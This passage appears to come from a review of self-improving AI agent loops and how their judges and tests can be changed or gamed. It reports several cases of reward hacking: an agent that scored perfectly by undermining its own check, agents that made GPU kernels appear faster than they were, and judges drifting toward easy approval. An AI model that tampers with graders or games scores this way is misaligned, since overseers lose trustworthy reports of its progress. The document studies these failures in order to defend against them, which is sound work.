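People made 113 repairs to the tests, the evaluator and the rest of the harness, about two for every change the agents got accepted. Without a count of these repairs, a reader might credit the agents with progress that people made possible. The project is a single long run without a control group, so we can't tell from it how much each problem contributed.

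Other robot projects have had more success. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a loop is allowed to change only text, and it keeps a change only after a paired comparison with the previous version. In four of six fresh runs, the resulting agents passed 24 to 42 more of 99 trials than the starting agent by the evaluator's count, and 25 to 48 more on a separate final set. The other two runs kept the starting agent. The similar gains on both sets are consistent with a real improvement. A simpler loop without the comparison lost its gains, but it also lacked several other features.

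Testing the complete task helps catch errors that checks of single steps miss. In one task from *ReSkill* (2026), 24 of the 26 remaining failures had passed every step-level check.

### When the judge changes

Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, and an automatic check scored each attempt. One version got a perfect score by undermining the check, without solving the problem. An agent that edits its own code can interfere with anything that code controls, including the records a grader relies on.

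Some systems are designed to change their own judge. Among the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found 14 that let the system change its evaluator, scoring rules or tests. Eight of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference to control those changes.

Scores from before and after a change of judge are not on the same scale. Suppose a judge accepts 60 of V0's 100 answers. The loop then adopts a more lenient judge, which would accept 80 of the same answers, and the next version scores 78. The recorded score rises by 18 points, although the new judge would score V0 2 points higher than the new version. A stricter judge could similarly hide a real improvement.

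Scoring V0 again with the new judge makes the two versions comparable. But the comparison only shows which version the new judge scores higher, and the new judge may be worse than the old one. The same problem arises when an agent replaces its utility function, and both cases call for a standard that the agent cannot change.

### The case for letting the judge improve

A fixed test can hold back progress because it stops distinguishing between versions once they all pass it. In a blog post about their work on evolving evaluators, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their searches stalled in this way when the evaluation never changed. Many tasks, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no automatic test. A loop that writes papers therefore needs a judge, and a weak judge will soon stop being useful as the writer improves.

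Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the judges evolve along with the agents. The name refers to a biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The search builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and works as follows:

1. The run consists of several epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents' work that needs a judge.
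2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known labels. For paper reviewers, the labels are real decisions to accept or reject papers. For graders of mathematical proofs, they are human grades.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate on the anchor takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
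4. The system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and scores old agents again when it needs them.

The cautious estimate in step 3 is a low quantile of the accuracies plausible given the results so far. At the 5% quantile, an evaluator with 9 correct judgements out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 40 out of 50 gets about 0.69. The second evaluator ranks higher despite its lower success rate because there is more evidence of its accuracy.

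If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, the replacement can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the evaluator it replaces. For example, if the estimates are off by at most 2 points, the replacement can be at most 4 points worse. This limits how far the judge can drift, but only on the kind of work in the anchor.

Erasing the old scores matters because they reflect the old evaluator's preferences. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the agents' ranking. Scoring everything again after every evaluation would take a lot of computation, so the system replaces evaluators less and less often.

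### Results of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The baseline for the Red Queen Gödel Machine is a similar search whose evaluators never changed. DeepSWE, like Polyglot, is a coding benchmark with automatic tests. The results below come from tasks that neither search used. A panel of AI reviewers judged the papers, and a panel of AI graders judged the proofs. The rows without the system's own judge leave out the reviewer or grader that the system had evolved.

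| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, whole panel | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Papers accepted, without the system's own judge | 25.7% | 42.0% |
| Average proof score out of 7, whole panel | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Average proof score out of 7, without the system's own judge | 3.60 | 4.03 |

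The coding results are the most convincing because automatic tests measured them. These searches used an evolving code reviewer only alongside the tests. The DeepSWE result therefore shows that a learned judge can be a useful second signal, but not that it could safely replace the tests.

The papers did better even without the system's own reviewer on the panel, so that reviewer's bias does not explain the gain. But all the remaining reviewers were AI systems, and no human reviewed the papers. One AI reviewer accepted 1% of the baseline's papers and another accepted 64% of them, so the two were not measuring the same thing. Zhou's results show that the reviewers may also share a preference for writing that only looks convincing.

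For proofs, which system scores higher depends on the grading panel. With the full panel, a proof-writing system designed by people scored 4.07 and the evolved system scored 4.33. Without the evolved grader, the human-designed system scored 4.08 and the evolved one 4.03. These differences are all small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 0.4 points for each full-panel score. The evolved system also took about four times as much search as the baseline, and the one found with a more similar amount of search only matched the baseline.

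Iacob and colleagues also used the system to correct a known bias. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time the system replaced its reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions. Similar rates don't prove that the reviewer is fair, because nobody established how good the AI-written papers were. If they were worse than the human ones, a fair reviewer would accept fewer of them.

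Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that a fixed reference keeps an evolving judge's evaluation from drifting but also limits it to what that reference can measure. As a first attempt to go beyond the reference, they rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers, which depended on the team's own judgement of what the reviewers were doing wrong.

### Using the reference only to decide when to stop

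A fixed reference can also limit score gaming. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge answers against lists of criteria. A copy of the same model checked the judge's reasoning and assigned the rewards without using correct labels.

In the first design, the judge and the checker both answered "yes" or "no" in the same format. Training made "yes" more likely in both roles, so rewards rose but the judge's accuracy did not. When the checker gave a score from 0 to 4 instead, rewards and accuracy rose together. The new scale removed one shortcut, but the team does not claim to have removed all of them.

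The team decided when to stop with the help of a small set of examples that people had verified. If $A$ is the judge's accuracy on them and $e$ is the checker's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, the index is

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}.$$

Suppose the accuracy $A$ is 0.80 and the checker's error $e$ is 0.10, so the index is 0.87. If more training raises $A$ to 0.84 but doubles $e$ to 0.20, the index falls to 0.81. The judge still seems to be improving, but its rewards are becoming less trustworthy, so training should stop.

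With this method, a model with 9 billion weights gained 12.9 points of accuracy on the verified examples. The same examples determined when to stop, so this result is not an independent audit. Gains on separate benchmarks in medicine, summarisation and professional work are better evidence that the judge improved.

### Which defences work

Hidden tests are the best defence against memorised answers and code written only to pass the visible tests. They no longer provide an independent check once a loop uses their results to choose changes, and they can miss whole categories of errors, as the supervised compiler's test suite did. An experimenter can regularly replace some of the tests and ask someone who has not seen the agent's work to write the new ones.

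Convincing explanations don't affect checks that run the agent's code, but these checks can contain errors, like the sphere in Wang's evaluator. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, agents found several ways to make their code appear faster than it was. The developers responded by running submissions in a protected environment and having a language model inspect the code first. This brings back a judge that can make mistakes, but its job is narrower than rating the code's overall quality.

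Adding more graders of the same kind can backfire. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Graders are more useful if they get their information in different ways, for example by running the code, solving the problem independently or asking an expert.

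A fixed reference is essential if the judge can change. It should include work that the agent produced after optimisation, as Chen and colleagues recommend for validating AI judges. A judge might agree with experts on 95% of ordinary answers and still accept most of the wrong answers that an agent has learned to write for it. Experts therefore have to label new examples as the agent changes, which costs money and means the reference is no longer completely fixed. Keeping the old examples as a separate set makes it possible to compare all versions of the judge on the same scale.

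None of this helps if the agent can edit the grader or its records, so both should be kept where the agent cannot write to them. An agent's complaints about its grader can still be useful. Wang reports that when the agents refused to change a skill and explained why, they had often found a real fault in the tests. He proposes letting agents suggest repairs to the grader, then replaying past decisions under each repair to see which decisions would change. People could then review those decisions before accepting the repair.
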